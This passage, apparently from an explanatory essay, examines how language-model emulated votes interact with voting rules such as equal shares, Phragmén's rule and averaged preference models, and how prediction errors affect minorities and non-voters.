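Equal shares now funds C first, because eight people can split its cost, and then A. The original seven voters have about 1.4 units left between them, too little for B, and the two remaining X voters have 2 units, too little for X. The rule stops with 4 of the 10 units unspent.

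Rey and Maly's *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) explains that equal shares nearly always needs an extra step to deal with leftover money. In the procedure Boehmer and colleagues used, the organisers repeatedly recalculate the result with slightly larger virtual shares until the winners would cost more than the real budget. They then spend any remaining money on the most popular projects that fit. In the example, B becomes affordable once each voter has about 1.23 units, while X would need 1.5. The final winners are A, B and C.

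Phragmén's rule gives the same result, because B's supporters have enough money after 74 minutes and the two X voters would need 90.

| Rule | Winners with the real votes | Winners with one misread vote |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity-first | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Equal shares | A, B, X | A, B, C |
| Phragmén's rule | A, B, X | A, B, C |

Popularity-first funding is the most reliable of the three rules if reliability means that prediction errors rarely change the outcome. But it gave the minority nothing even without those errors, so they could not reduce what the minority received.

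A smaller mistake can also keep X from winning. Suppose the model correctly predicts that all three minority voters approve X but wrongly adds an approval of C for one of them. That voter now helps to pay for C, which leaves the three with 2.625 units for X, which costs 3. The result then depends on how the city spends the leftover money. X wins if the city raises everyone's virtual share, because X becomes affordable before B, but B wins if the city simply funds the most popular remaining project.

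Proportional rules can fund the wrong projects even when a model predicts the right number of votes for each one. Suppose it correctly gives A, B and C seven votes each and X three, but assigns the X approvals to three of the seven majority voters and leaves the minority's ballots blank. Popularity-first funding uses only the totals, so its outcome stays the same. Under equal shares, the three voters assigned to X have already spent most of their money on A and B, so X loses. For these rules, a model must therefore predict which approvals appear together on the same ballot as well as the totals, and simulated people often lack the combinations of views that real people hold.

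### 363 emulated elections

In a study published in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2026, Majumdar and colleagues ran the largest test of how these rules work with emulated votes. They emulated 363 elections by combining different votes, models, profiles, ballot formats and counting rules.

The American data came from the ANES surveys of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The rest came from City Idea, a participatory budget that the Swiss city of Aarau ran in 2023. The city had 50,000 francs to spend, and 1,703 people voted on 33 projects, from a 1,500-franc bread tour to a 25,000-franc water playground. Each voter divided 10 points among at least three projects. Before the vote, residents answered a survey with five hypothetical projects, such as litter bins in the woods and better bike lanes.

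The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, GPT-3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Llama3-8B, all far weaker than the best models of December 2026. The Aarau profiles were unusually detailed. Besides demographics and political interests, they could include which kinds of project a person supported, which groups they wanted to benefit and what they expected from a fair result.

The researchers measured agreement by comparing projects in pairs. When a person preferred one project to the other, the researchers checked whether the emulated ballot showed the same preference. They left out ties.

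| Vote | Options | People emulated | Individual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | about 17,000 | 84.5% |
| Aarau survey | 5 | 3,314 | 28.0% |
| Aarau budget vote | 33 | 505 | 5.7% |

The models predicted choices between two presidential candidates reasonably well, but choices among 33 local projects very poorly. Information about the projects a person liked helped most. Removing it lowered agreement by 18.1%, compared with 3.5% for political interests. A neural network trained on the voters' choices did only slightly better than the language models, so much of the difficulty may come from how little information the profiles contain about such a complicated choice.

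The models' votes were also less consistent than people's across ballot formats, such as approving projects and dividing points among them. People's votes were 97% consistent, GPT-4o mini's 74% and DeepSeek R1's 69%. A city that used emulated votes could therefore get different preferences from the same model just by changing the ballot format.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini predicted the right winner in all three American elections, but the study's supplement shows large errors in the predicted margins.

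| Election | Lead in the survey | Lead with GPT-3.5 | Lead with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17.8 points | 30.3 points | 25.6 points |
| 2016 | 4.0 points | 14.4 points | 8.8 points |
| 2020 | 16.0 points | 12.3 points | 5.3 points |

In 2020, GPT-4o mini understated the lead by almost 11 points. The same error in 2016 would have made it predict the wrong winner. The models' correct predictions of the winners are therefore weak evidence that a majority count can absorb their errors. Two of the elections were not close, and in the third both models erred in the leader's favour.

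### How outcomes can be right when ballots are wrong

In Aarau, the emulated outcomes matched the human outcomes much more closely than the individual emulated ballots matched the human ballots. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, the emulated and human outcomes agreed 69.9% on average, a reported 31.6% higher than under popularity-first funding.

Predicted ballots can produce similar winners to the real ones even when they agree little with individual residents' actual votes, because none of the three rules takes account of who cast which ballot. If a model shuffled the real ballots among residents, it would misrepresent almost everyone, but every rule would still choose the same projects. To reproduce an outcome, a model needs a realistic collection of ballots, which it can partly achieve by estimating roughly which projects are widely popular.

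Another explanation, from Majumdar and colleagues, is that cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares. Aarau's budget is about 29 francs for each of its 1,703 voters. The bread tour could win if about 51 people spent their whole share on it, while a 20,000-franc paradise for wild bees would need about 681. If the bread tour had 300 supporters, a model could miss four out of five of them and still leave enough to pay for it, but if the bee project had 700, missing 5% would leave too few.

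Proportional rules' resilience to prediction errors comes partly from the cheap projects they often choose. That resilience would help a minority that wants a 500-franc event much more than one that needs an expensive building.

### Are fair rules really more resilient?

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fair voting rules are more resilient to the models' errors, and call this a "win-win" for voters. One difficulty with this conclusion is that the rules can select different numbers of winners. Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024) report in *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* that equal shares chose 17 projects in Aarau, ten more than popularity-first funding would have.

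A high agreement score is easier to get when more projects win. Suppose there are 33 projects, and the score covers every pair in which the human outcome selects one project and rejects the other. The score is the percentage of those pairs in which the emulated outcome makes the same choice. If a model replaces two of seven winners with losing projects, it scores (5/7) × (24/26), or 66%. If it replaces two of 17 winners, it scores (15/17) × (14/16), or 77%. A random choice of projects would also score higher with more winners, averaging 17% with seven and 26% with 17.

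To check for this problem, the researchers counted only the most popular equal-shares winners, as many as popularity-first funding chose. The advantage fell from 31.6% to 22.8% but remained statistically significant. This control may still favour equal shares, because it keeps only that rule's most popular winners, which are probably the safest, while keeping all of the other rule's winners, including the borderline ones.

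Boehmer and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They took 460 real participatory budgeting votes, changed a small proportion of the approvals at random and recounted, repeating this 100 times for each level of noise. For each level, the table shows how many of the 460 votes had a different outcome more than half the time at that level or lower.

| Rule | Up to 5% noise | Up to 10% noise | Up to 25% noise |
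|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity-first | 17 | 34 | 77 |
| Phragmén's rule | 47 | 86 | 151 |
| Equal shares | 75 | 121 | 187 |

Equal shares was the most fragile of these rules. In one vote, changing about 55 approvals, or 0.026% of the total, cut the chance of funding a project that cost 120,000 from 100% to 49%. When it lost, four cheaper projects won instead. The researchers explain that under the proportional rules, an extra approval also changes how much each supporter pays, and so how much they have left for later projects.

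The two studies measure changes in the outcome differently, which helps reconcile their results. Boehmer and colleagues counted an outcome as changed if even one project was different, which is more likely when the list of winners is longer. Majumdar and colleagues measured how much of the outcome stayed the same, which tends to be higher for a longer list. Boehmer and colleagues also found that, averaged over all 460 votes, more than 95% of the original winners kept their funding under every rule. Prediction errors seem more likely to change at least one winning project under proportional rules, but the other winners usually keep their funding.

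*Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023) offers evidence more favourable to equal shares. About 1,800 people voted in one of four imaginary city budgets, using six ballot formats. With equal shares, the winners rarely changed when only a random quarter to a half of the voters were counted, or when the ballot format changed. Popularity-first outcomes were much more sensitive to both. But every ballot came from a real person, so the experiment did not test what happens when bad predictions add false preferences to the count.

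Neither experiment reproduces the kind of error language models make. Boehmer and colleagues used random noise that left at least three-quarters of each ballot's entries unchanged on average, while the language models in the Aarau study got most individual preferences wrong. Qi and colleagues accept that counting votes absorbs random inconsistencies, but found that it does not absorb errors shared by a demographic group. Their study shares two authors with the Aarau one and tested this only in two-candidate elections. Nobody seems to have measured how much systematic errors about a particular group affect its share of a real city budget under each voting rule.

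### Replacing missing ballots

Majumdar and colleagues also asked whether emulated votes could restore an outcome that abstention had changed. Nobody knows how the real non-voters in Aarau would have voted, so they used 252 voters who answered surveys before and after the vote. Within this group, they identified people who resembled likely abstainers because they had weak digital skills, little political engagement or little trust in institutions.

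The researchers removed some of these people's ballots and recalculated the winners. They then put emulated ballots in their place and calculated the winners again. Their measure was the share of the lost agreement that the emulated ballots recovered:

recovery = (agreement with emulated ballots − agreement without them) ÷ (1 − agreement without them)

If removing the ballots reduces agreement with the full human outcome to 80%, and adding the emulated ballots raises it to 90%, the recovery is 50%. The recovery is negative if the emulated ballots reduce agreement further.

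Emulated votes helped more for likely abstainers than for randomly chosen voters. With GPT-3.5 and equal shares, emulating 94 of the 126 people with low engagement recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement than emulating random voters did. The advantage was about 40% for people with weak digital skills and 25% for those with little trust. Across the three groups, recovery was 7.5% higher with the proportional rules than with popularity-first funding, and 6.7% higher after controlling for the number of winners.

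The effects look smaller when measured in projects. Under both equal shares and popularity-first funding, the emulated ballots corrected three funding decisions for people with weak digital skills, two for those with low engagement and three for those with little trust. Emulating likely abstainers corrected more decisions on average than emulating random voters, by 0.71 under equal shares and 0.47 under popularity-first funding. With so few projects, one different decision could change the percentages a lot.

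Emulated ballots more often restored winners that abstention had removed when the missing voters were likely abstainers, but more often removed projects that should not have won when the missing voters were random. Restoring a lost winner probably matters more to the missing voters, because they may have supported it.

Missing voters also changed the outcome less under equal shares. When a random half of Aarau's voters were missing, the winners changed by an average of 1.9 projects under equal shares and 3.6 under popularity-first funding, counting both additions and removals. In the five-project survey vote, removing the likely abstainers didn't change the equal-shares outcome, so a model had nothing to correct. A city worried about low turnout might therefore gain more from changing its counting rule than from using a model to emulate the missing voters.

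### The right winners and fair treatment

A high agreement score does not show that every group kept its influence. If an emulated outcome matches the human outcome on 15 of 17 projects, the two it misses could be the only ones that a group of elderly residents wanted. The human outcome may also be unfair itself, and a high score shows only that the emulated outcome is close to it. In the ten-voter example, popularity-first funding had perfect agreement, but the minority got nothing in either outcome.

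A more direct test would compare how much money goes to projects that each group's members actually approved, first with their own votes and then with emulated ones. With the real votes, equal shares spends 6 units on projects the majority wants and 3 on the one the minority wants. When one voter's approvals are predicted wrongly, it spends all 9 units on projects the majority wants and none on the minority's, even though two of the three winners stay the same.

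Majumdar and colleagues do not report such a comparison by gender, education or migration background. Their closest evidence comes from Aarau's districts. With equal shares, emulating a district's likely abstainers recovered more agreement than emulating random voters in 15 of 17 districts, and only slightly less in the other two. With popularity-first funding, it recovered less in seven districts. This favours equal shares, but the 252 people average only about 15 per district, so chance could explain many of the differences. Agreement was also measured on the outcome for the whole city, which doesn't show whether a district's residents got the projects they wanted.

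Some personal characteristics were linked to prediction errors. In Aarau, support for projects that benefit the elderly was associated with less accurate emulated ballots. In the American elections, left-wing voters were easier to predict, and being white was associated with more errors. Equal shares can give a group its own part of the budget, but if the model is wrong about what that group wants, that group's share goes to the wrong projects.

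The Aarau data also include few of the voters whom models have most often misjudged elsewhere, namely conservatives and people with little education. About 78% of the participants in the budget-vote data leaned left, and two-thirds were in the two highest education categories. The overall agreement score therefore reveals little about how the models treated these two groups.

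## Averaging everyone into one model, or choosing a proportional set

The rules described so far count each emulated vote as a separate ballot. Some proposals instead merge everyone's predicted preferences into a single model that makes every decision. A minority then wins less than its share of the decisions that people disagree about, even if the model has learned everyone's preferences perfectly. Other designs keep people's preferences separate and guarantee every large enough group, including minorities, some of the decisions or some of the statements in a summary of public opinion. These guarantees weaken as the predictions get worse.

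### One list of weights for everyone

The best-known averaging design comes from research on self-driving cars. On a website called the Moral Machine, people saw a car that could not avoid an accident and chose which of two groups it should hit. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18 million of these choices, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that could make such decisions itself. It works in four steps:

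1. Ask people to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn each person's preferences from these choices, as a list of weights. Each weight shows how much one feature of an outcome, such as the number of victims or their age, matters to that person.
3. Average the lists into one.
4. When a new case comes up, multiply each outcome's features by the averaged weights, add up the results, and choose the outcome with the highest score.

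The researchers meant the system only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the accident had failed and the law did not settle what to do.

In principle, the last step is still a vote, because the averaged model implies how many people would rank the outcomes in each order. But Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, for the kinds of model they considered, the outcome with the highest average score would be a winner under many common voting rules. They present this as an advantage, since nobody has to argue about the rule or carry out a slow calculation. The drawback for a minority is that, once the lists have been averaged, switching to another of these rules can't restore any influence it has lost.

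### Why the minority wins less than its share

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out how often a minority gets its way when it disagrees with the majority. They studied a population of two groups, with identical preferences within each group.

Suppose outcomes have two features. The majority cares only about the first, so its weights are (1, 0), and the minority cares only about the second, so its weights are (0, 1). If the minority is 30% of the population, the average weights are (0.7, 0.3). Suppose also that one option is better by a on the first feature, and the other is better by b on the second. The averaged model scores the minority's preferred option higher only if 0.3 × b is larger than 0.7 × a, so b must be more than about 2.3 times a.

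Geometry shows how often this happens. Each list of weights is an arrow, and in this example the two groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart. The average lies between them, 23 degrees from the majority's arrow. The difference between two options is also an arrow, and Feffer and colleagues assume that it is equally likely to point in any direction. Two lists of weights then disagree about a proportion of cases equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The groups disagree about 90/180, or half, of all cases. The average disagrees with the majority about 23/180, or 13%, and these are exactly the disputes that the minority wins. Dividing 13% by 50% gives 26%. In general,

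minority's share of disputes = angle between average and majority ÷ angle between the groups

If the minority is a proportion α of the population and the groups are θ degrees apart, the angle φ between the average and the majority comes from

tan φ = α sin θ ÷ (1 − α + α cos θ)

The table shows the results for minorities of three sizes.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Won by a 10% minority | Won by a 30% minority | Won by a 40% minority |
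|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| 90° | 50% | 7% | 26% | 37% |
| 150° | 83% | 2% | 13% | 26% |

When the groups nearly agree, the minority wins almost exactly its share of disputes. As they disagree more, more of the minority's weights point the opposite way from the majority's and cancel out. At 150 degrees, a 30% minority wins only 13%, and if the groups want exact opposites, it wins none. By the standard of due influence, averaging is therefore least fair to the minorities that disagree most with everyone else.

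This minority still does better under averaging than under a separate majority vote on each case, where it would lose every dispute. The disputes it wins under averaging are those in which the options differ most on the feature it cares about. However, it gets less than a proportional share.

The exact percentages will not carry over to real elections or decisions, because people within a real group differ and real cases are not spread evenly in all directions. But Feffer and colleagues say the problem persists when group members differ.

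They also assume that every list has the same length and that people state their weights directly. A system that learns weights from people's choices could add another bias, because such models usually give smaller weights to people whose choices look inconsistent. If a minority's preferences are harder to learn, its weights might be half as large as they should be. Without a correction for length, the 30% minority in the 90-degree example would then win only 13% of disputes instead of 26%, even though the model had correctly identified what the minority wants.

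### When people misstate their preferences

The results get worse for the minority if people can report false preferences. In the 90-degree example, the majority could pretend to dislike the minority's feature and report weights of about (0.90, −0.43). The average would then be

0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0)

The resulting average points in the same direction as the majority's true preferences, so the majority wins every dispute. The minority can exaggerate too, but it can turn the average by at most 25 degrees, and the majority can always turn it back.

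Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins all the disputes in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group could gain by changing its report. No stable outcome exists if the groups are close to opposites and similar in size. For a 30% minority, this happens when the angle between the groups is at least about 155 degrees, and for a 45% minority, at least about 125 degrees. They argue informally that the members of a group would not need to coordinate, as long as each knew the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average.

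Few survey respondents would have this information or bother to use it. Software agents that report weights for their owners might, because finding the best false report takes only a short calculation.

Feffer and colleagues consider two other ways to combine the lists. One takes the median of each weight instead of the average. In their two-group model, this removes the reward for lying, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest, because the median person always belongs to it. The other picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. A 30% minority then wins 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying. But economists have long objected that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked. If the system drew only once and used the result for every later case, the minority would have a 30% chance of deciding every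 case and would otherwise decide none.

They conclude that a better formula can't reconcile conflicting values by itself, and that people may also need ways to debate them.

### Giving each group its turn

Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, offer a reply that does not depend on chance. They keep a separate model for each voter and let the models vote on every case. The counting rule gives more say to voters who have often lost earlier decisions. If 30% of voters always agree, they should get their way in about 30% of the decisions.

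One such rule adapts Phragmén's method, which the previous section described for budgets. Each decision creates a burden of 1, which its supporters share. The rule chooses the option whose most burdened supporter would carry the least. Suppose seven voters always want A and three always want B. The table shows the burden each supporter would carry if their option won.

| Decision | Burden if A wins | Burden if B wins | Winner |
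|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.33 | A |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.33 | A |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.33 | B |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.67 | A |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | A |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.67 | B |

After ten decisions, A has won seven times and B three times. Choosing the more popular option each time would have given A all ten.

Groups that agree only some of the time also get a guarantee. Suppose n voters face a series of decisions, and the members of a group share an approved option in k of them. If the group has at least ℓ × n/k members, then at least ℓ decisions must each be approved by at least one member. With 100 voters and ten decisions, 30 voters who agree every time are guaranteed three such decisions, while 30 voters who agree in only five are guaranteed one. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a different member can approve each decision. One person in the first group might like only one of the three.

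The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal budget to spend over the whole series of decisions. If a group always agrees, the method ensures that at least one member approves of the group's full share of decisions. But it can fail a group that agrees only early on. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, 100 voters make ten decisions. For the first seven, 70 voters want one option and 30 want another. For the last three, the 70 still agree, but each of the 30 wants something different. The 70 can split the price of each early decision among more people, so they win all seven and use up their money. The 30 still have their money, but no longer agree on an option to spend it on. Most ways of settling the remaining decisions also give those to the 70. Phragmén's rule would have given the 30 voters the third and sixth decisions.

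A third rule, proportional approval voting, gives the strongest guarantee of the three. It counts the first decision that a voter approves as 1 point, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and chooses the series of decisions with the most points. It therefore needs all the votes in advance, which is possible for a long ballot but not for a system that has to respond to events. Phragmén's rule can be applied to each case as it arrives.

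Chandak and colleagues tested these rules on real ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado, where people had voted on many offices and proposals at once. Proportional approval voting spread satisfaction more evenly among voters than picking the most popular option each time, and it lowered average satisfaction only very slightly.

The researchers also returned to the Moral Machine. Each participant had answered only about 13 questions, too few to learn one person's preferences well, so they trained one model for each of 197 countries and treated the countries as voters. They generated 100 decisions with 100 options each, selected so that the countries would disagree. For comparison, they trained a single combined model on 100 answers from every country and used it alone to make the same decisions.

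In 84% of the decisions, the combined model made the same choice as simple approval voting, which picks the option that most countries prefer. Although the model was trained equally on every country, its choices mostly matched the largest bloc's preferences rather than a proportional blend of all countries' views. The proportional rules distributed satisfaction more equally and left the least satisfied quarter of countries better off.

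This experiment supports the criticism of merged models only indirectly, because the researchers pooled the countries' answers instead of averaging the models' weights. Treating countries as voters also hides minorities within each country. And the researchers measured satisfaction using the models' predictions, so the results do not show whether anyone in those countries would have been happier with the decisions.

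If groups take turns, two identical cases could end differently because a different group was due a win. That seems acceptable for choosing a city's festivals but hard to defend for deciding whom a self-driving car hits. Taking turns also doesn't prevent strategic voting. Earlier research has proved that under any proportional rule of this kind, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

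### Training one model on everybody's ratings

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a single scoring model to all the comparisons, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result in *Distortion of AI Alignment* as a model that serves a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain comparisons that came from many different people.

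They ask whether this even makes users satisfied on average. They assume that someone who values two answers at u(x) and u(y), on a scale from 0 to 1, prefers x with a probability of

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

Here β shows how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If β is close to 0, they choose almost at random.

Suppose 70% of users value answer X at 0.3 and answer Y at 0, while the other 30% value X at 0 and Y at 1. Y has the higher average value, 0.30 compared with 0.21. But if β is 10, the majority picks X 95% of the time and the minority almost never does, so X wins 67% of all comparisons and gets the higher score. The comparisons show that the majority prefers X, but not how weak that preference is. If β is 1, the majority's weak preference makes its choices nearly random, so X wins only 48% of comparisons and Y correctly gets the higher score.

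The distortion of a training method is the worst case of this loss:

distortion = best possible average satisfaction ÷ average satisfaction achieved

In the example with β at 10, the distortion is 0.30 ÷ 0.21, or about 1.4. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. With β at 10, this means that for any method, there is some population where it could achieve only about a fifth of the best possible average.

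The usual method does worse than this. Its distortion is at least about β, even if the developer sets no limit on how much training can change the model. Developers normally keep the trained model close to the original one, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β or, for some ways of choosing which answers people compare, have no upper limit. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, stays at about β/2 in both situations. These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how much users of real chatbots lose.

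Low distortion does not protect minorities, because it concerns only the average. If 90% of users love one answer and 10% love another just as much, giving everyone the majority's answer produces the highest average and a perfect distortion of 1, but the minority gets nothing. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats training on human ratings as an election based on a sample of people and issues. It shows that, with enough data, siding with the majority on each yes-or-no issue comes close to maximising the total number of people who agree with the outcome. Training can therefore work as intended and still leave out a minority on every issue that divides it from the majority.

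### A guarantee for groups that are large enough

Instead of one compromise, a system could choose several options that between them represent the population. Justified representation is the basic standard for this. Suppose n voters are choosing k winners, and each voter approves some of the candidates. The winners provide justified representation if

every group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same candidate includes at least one voter who approves a winner

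With 100 voters and five winners, any 20 voters who agree on a candidate should be able to secure one winner, because each winner should represent a fifth of the voters.

The standard has three limits that matter for minorities. A group of 15 has no claim in this example, however strongly its members agree, and a minority of 3% could only be sure of a claim if there were at least 34 winners. Large groups have no claim if their members want different things. Satisfying one member of a group of 20 can be enough to meet the standard, even if the other 19 get nothing.

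Justified representation also gives larger groups no extra guarantee. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a summary with one sentence for each opinion satisfies justified representation, even though it makes the two opinions look equally common.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a stricter standard for choosing a short list of written statements that portrays a population's opinions. Under balanced justified representation, it must be possible to match every person to one statement on the list, with equal numbers of people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group has a justified complaint. A group has one if all of the following are true:

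- It has at least n/k members.
- There is some statement that all of them would rate at or above a certain level.
- Every one of them rates their own matched statement below that level.

The comparison covers every statement that anyone could write, so a list can fail because of a statement that nobody proposed, whereas in an ordinary election a group can complain only about candidates who stood.

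### Writing the list with a language model

Nobody can rate every possible statement, so Fish and colleagues use a language model for two tasks. It predicts how a person would rate a statement, based on what that person has written or answered before, and it writes new statements that a given number of people should like. For a list of five statements and 100 people, the process runs as follows:

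1. Ask the model for a statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible.
2. Use the model to predict everyone's rating, match the statement to the 20 people with the highest ones, and remove these people.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until there are five statements.

If both tasks are done perfectly, the list always meets the stricter standard. Suppose it did not, and 20 people would all have rated some statement 5 or higher but were each matched with a statement they rated below 5. Consider the first of them to be removed. All 20 were still there at that point, so a statement with a 20th-highest rating of at least 5 was available. The process must therefore have chosen a statement that all 20 people it matched rated 5 or higher. The person removed was one of them, which contradicts the assumption that they rated their statement below 5.

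Fish and colleagues tried the process on abortion policy. They collected written opinions from 100 Americans and produced five statements, then showed them to 100 other Americans and matched each statement to 20 of these people. Of the second group, 84 felt their statement represented their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

This is stronger evidence than a model's own predictions would be, because real people judged the finished list. But it tests how well the list describes public opinion, and does not show that the model predicted each person's views correctly. The overall figure also doesn't show how different groups fared. If most of the 16 people who were less satisfied had belonged to one small group, the result would still have been 84%.

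### What happens when the predictions are wrong

The sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), works out what remains of the guarantee when the model makes mistakes. (This is a different paper from the Boehmer study of noise in budget votes.) The sequel also limits the total length of the list instead of the number of statements. In a 200-word list for 100 people, each person controls two words, so it takes 20 people to claim a 40-word statement.

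Four kinds of error matter:

- The predicted ratings can be off by up to e points.
- The statements the model writes may appeal to their supporters by up to d points less than the best ones would.
- They may have only a proportion g of the support that the best statement would have.
- The model may consider only statements shorter than the limit it was given, up to a proportion m of it.

A cohesive group is then sure of being represented only if it is larger than before by a factor of

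1 ÷ (g × m)

and the representation it gets can fall short by up to

2e + d

points. For example, suppose people rate statements from 1 to 6. If e and d are both 1 and g and m are both 0.85, the 40-word statement takes 28 people instead of 20. Even if all 28 would have given some statement a 6, the process promises only that at least one of them gets a statement worth 3 or more. If e and d are both 2 and g and m are both 0.7, it takes 41 people, and the possible shortfall is 6 points. On a six-point scale that promises nothing.

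Rating errors count twice because the model can overrate the statement it gives someone and underrate the one that person would have preferred. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other process could guarantee a smaller shortfall when predictions are this inaccurate.

These formulas describe the worst case. To see what is more typical, the researchers simulated 60 people with random opinions on five issues, and repeated this 100 times for each level of error. In one version, the errors were random. In the other, every rating was off by the maximum amount, and the model wrote the worst statements its error limits allowed. The table shows how many of the 100 lists broke the exact guarantee, and how satisfied people were with their matched statements when the errors were random.

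| Errors | Lists that broke the guarantee, random errors | Lists that broke it, worst-case errors | Average satisfaction | Satisfaction of the worst-off tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4.49 | 1.51 |
| Small (e = d = 1, g = m = 0.85) | 45 | 68 | 4.26 | 0.98 |
| Medium (e = d = 2, g = m = 0.7) | 100 | 100 | 3.44 | 0.53 |
| Large (e = d = 3, g = m = 0.55) | 100 | 100 | 2.95 | 0.22 |

Small errors reduced average satisfaction by only 5%, but reduced that of the worst-off tenth by 35%. A researcher who checked only the average would have missed most of the harm. But the violations were much less severe than the formulas allow, so the guarantee tends to weaken gradually instead of failing completely.

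Neither version tested errors concentrated in one group. The simulated people had random opinions and belonged to no groups, and the errors were the same size for everyone. This is a serious gap, because language models often make larger errors about some groups than others, and those errors tend to be in the same direction.

The formulas cover errors concentrated in one group only if e is set high enough for the worst-predicted person. Suppose 20 of 100 residents live in a poor district and want a clinic, but the model wrongly assumes that they want more police. It writes a statement about police, predicts that all 20 would rate it 6, and matches them to it, when they would actually rate it 2. The model is right about the other 80 residents, who get statements they like, but the poor district has no representation. The list would still pass a fairness check that relied on the same model's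 predictions. To discover the mistake, someone would have to show the list to people from the district.

Boehmer and colleagues also built a working version with GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than the strongest ones of December 2026. They applied it to three sets of drug reviews and to residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. To look for groups with a justified complaint, they tested 100 alternative statements per dataset. Between 5% and 19% of these exposed a violation, compared with 13% to 65% when they gave GPT-4o everyone's comments and asked it for a proportional summary. Telling a model to be fair again worked less well than a procedure that checks each group's claim.

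The researchers judged these lists against a separate set of GPT-4o predictions, not ratings from real people, and those predictions could share some of the same biases. They did compare the predictions with real votes on comments in Bowling Green. In this fairly easy test, the model gave higher average ratings to comments a person had voted for than to those they had voted against for 43 of 51 people (84%). Boehmer and colleagues warn that a model may favour some viewpoints, both in the ratings it predicts and in the statements it writes, and they intend the method to inform decisions, not make them.

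They would eventually like to apply it to participatory budgets, with a model generating city projects instead of statements. The model would have to estimate each project's cost as well as who wants it, which they considered beyond GPT-4o's abilities.

### One statement for the whole group

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, is designed to find a single statement that a group can accept. According to Fish and colleagues, it predicts how each participant would rank several candidate statements, then uses the Schulze voting method to combine the rankings. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators. Jarrett and colleagues tested their digital representatives in a closely related process, in which people criticised a draft and a model revised it.

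With only one winner, justified representation doesn't protect minorities, because the group size needed for a claim, n/k, is everyone, and they must all agree. Schulze's voting rule doesn't protect minorities either. If four of five people prefer one statement to every alternative, the rule selects it, whatever the fifth person thinks.

A minority can still influence the wording. Suppose one draft ignores the fifth person's criticism and another acknowledges it. If two of the other four also prefer the second draft, it wins three votes to two. But this only works if the model writes such a draft and enough of the majority like it. The procedure sets no minimum weight for a minority's criticism. To measure the weight it receives, researchers could compare how far the revised statement moves towards the minority's criticisms and towards the majority's, and check whether the ratio matches the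 sizes of the two sides.

A group that has to issue a joint recommendation may need a single statement rather than a proportional list of conflicting ones. But a reader who wants to know what the population thinks could read one consensus statement and not learn that a fifth of the people disagree.

Revel and Pénigaud describe another standard that some online discussion platforms use. Polis, for example, looks for statements that win support from people who otherwise have little in common. This can reveal agreement that political conflict has hidden, but it works against any demand that matters mainly to one group. Few people outside a small language community, for instance, have a reason to support translated ballots. Justified representation would give the community some protection if it was large enough, because at least one of its members would have to approve of something on the list,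 though not necessarily the translated ballots.

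## Standing in for people who do not vote

A voting rule can protect only the people whose votes are in the count, and poorer and less educated people are often missing from it. If a model could fill in their votes, the outcome might be fairer than that of a real election, even if some predictions were wrong. As an argument, this runs as follows:

1. Disadvantaged people vote less than others.
2. Election results and policies therefore lean towards the people who do vote.
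3. A model can predict what the absent people would have chosen.
4. The errors in its predictions do less harm than leaving those people out.
5. It is permissible to cast votes for people who stayed away.
6. So counting predicted votes for them would make elections fairer, and governments may do it.

### Who stays away

Disadvantaged Americans almost certainly vote less. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025), 82.5% of people with an advanced degree reported voting in 2024, compared with 52.5% of high school graduates.

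Some people say they voted when they did not, so official records are a better guide to turnout. *Higher Turnout, Greater Inequality?* (Rastogi and Laurison, 2025) used results from every precinct in the country. Turnout in the richest tenth of precincts was 17 percentage points higher than in the poorest tenth in 2016, and 27 points higher in 2020. The gap widened even though overall turnout in 2020 was the highest since 1908.

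The turnout gap between Black and White Americans also looks larger in official records. In Good Authority's *2024 brought high voter turnout*, Devin Caughey and three other political scientists estimated the 2024 gap at 11 percentage points from what people reported, and about 16 points once they included records of who had voted. Income and education explain part of the racial differences in turnout. *Racial/Ethnic and Socioeconomic Status Differences in Voting Behavior* found that adjusting for these and other factors reduced the gaps for Black and Native Americans, but Latinos were still significantly less likely to vote than White people.

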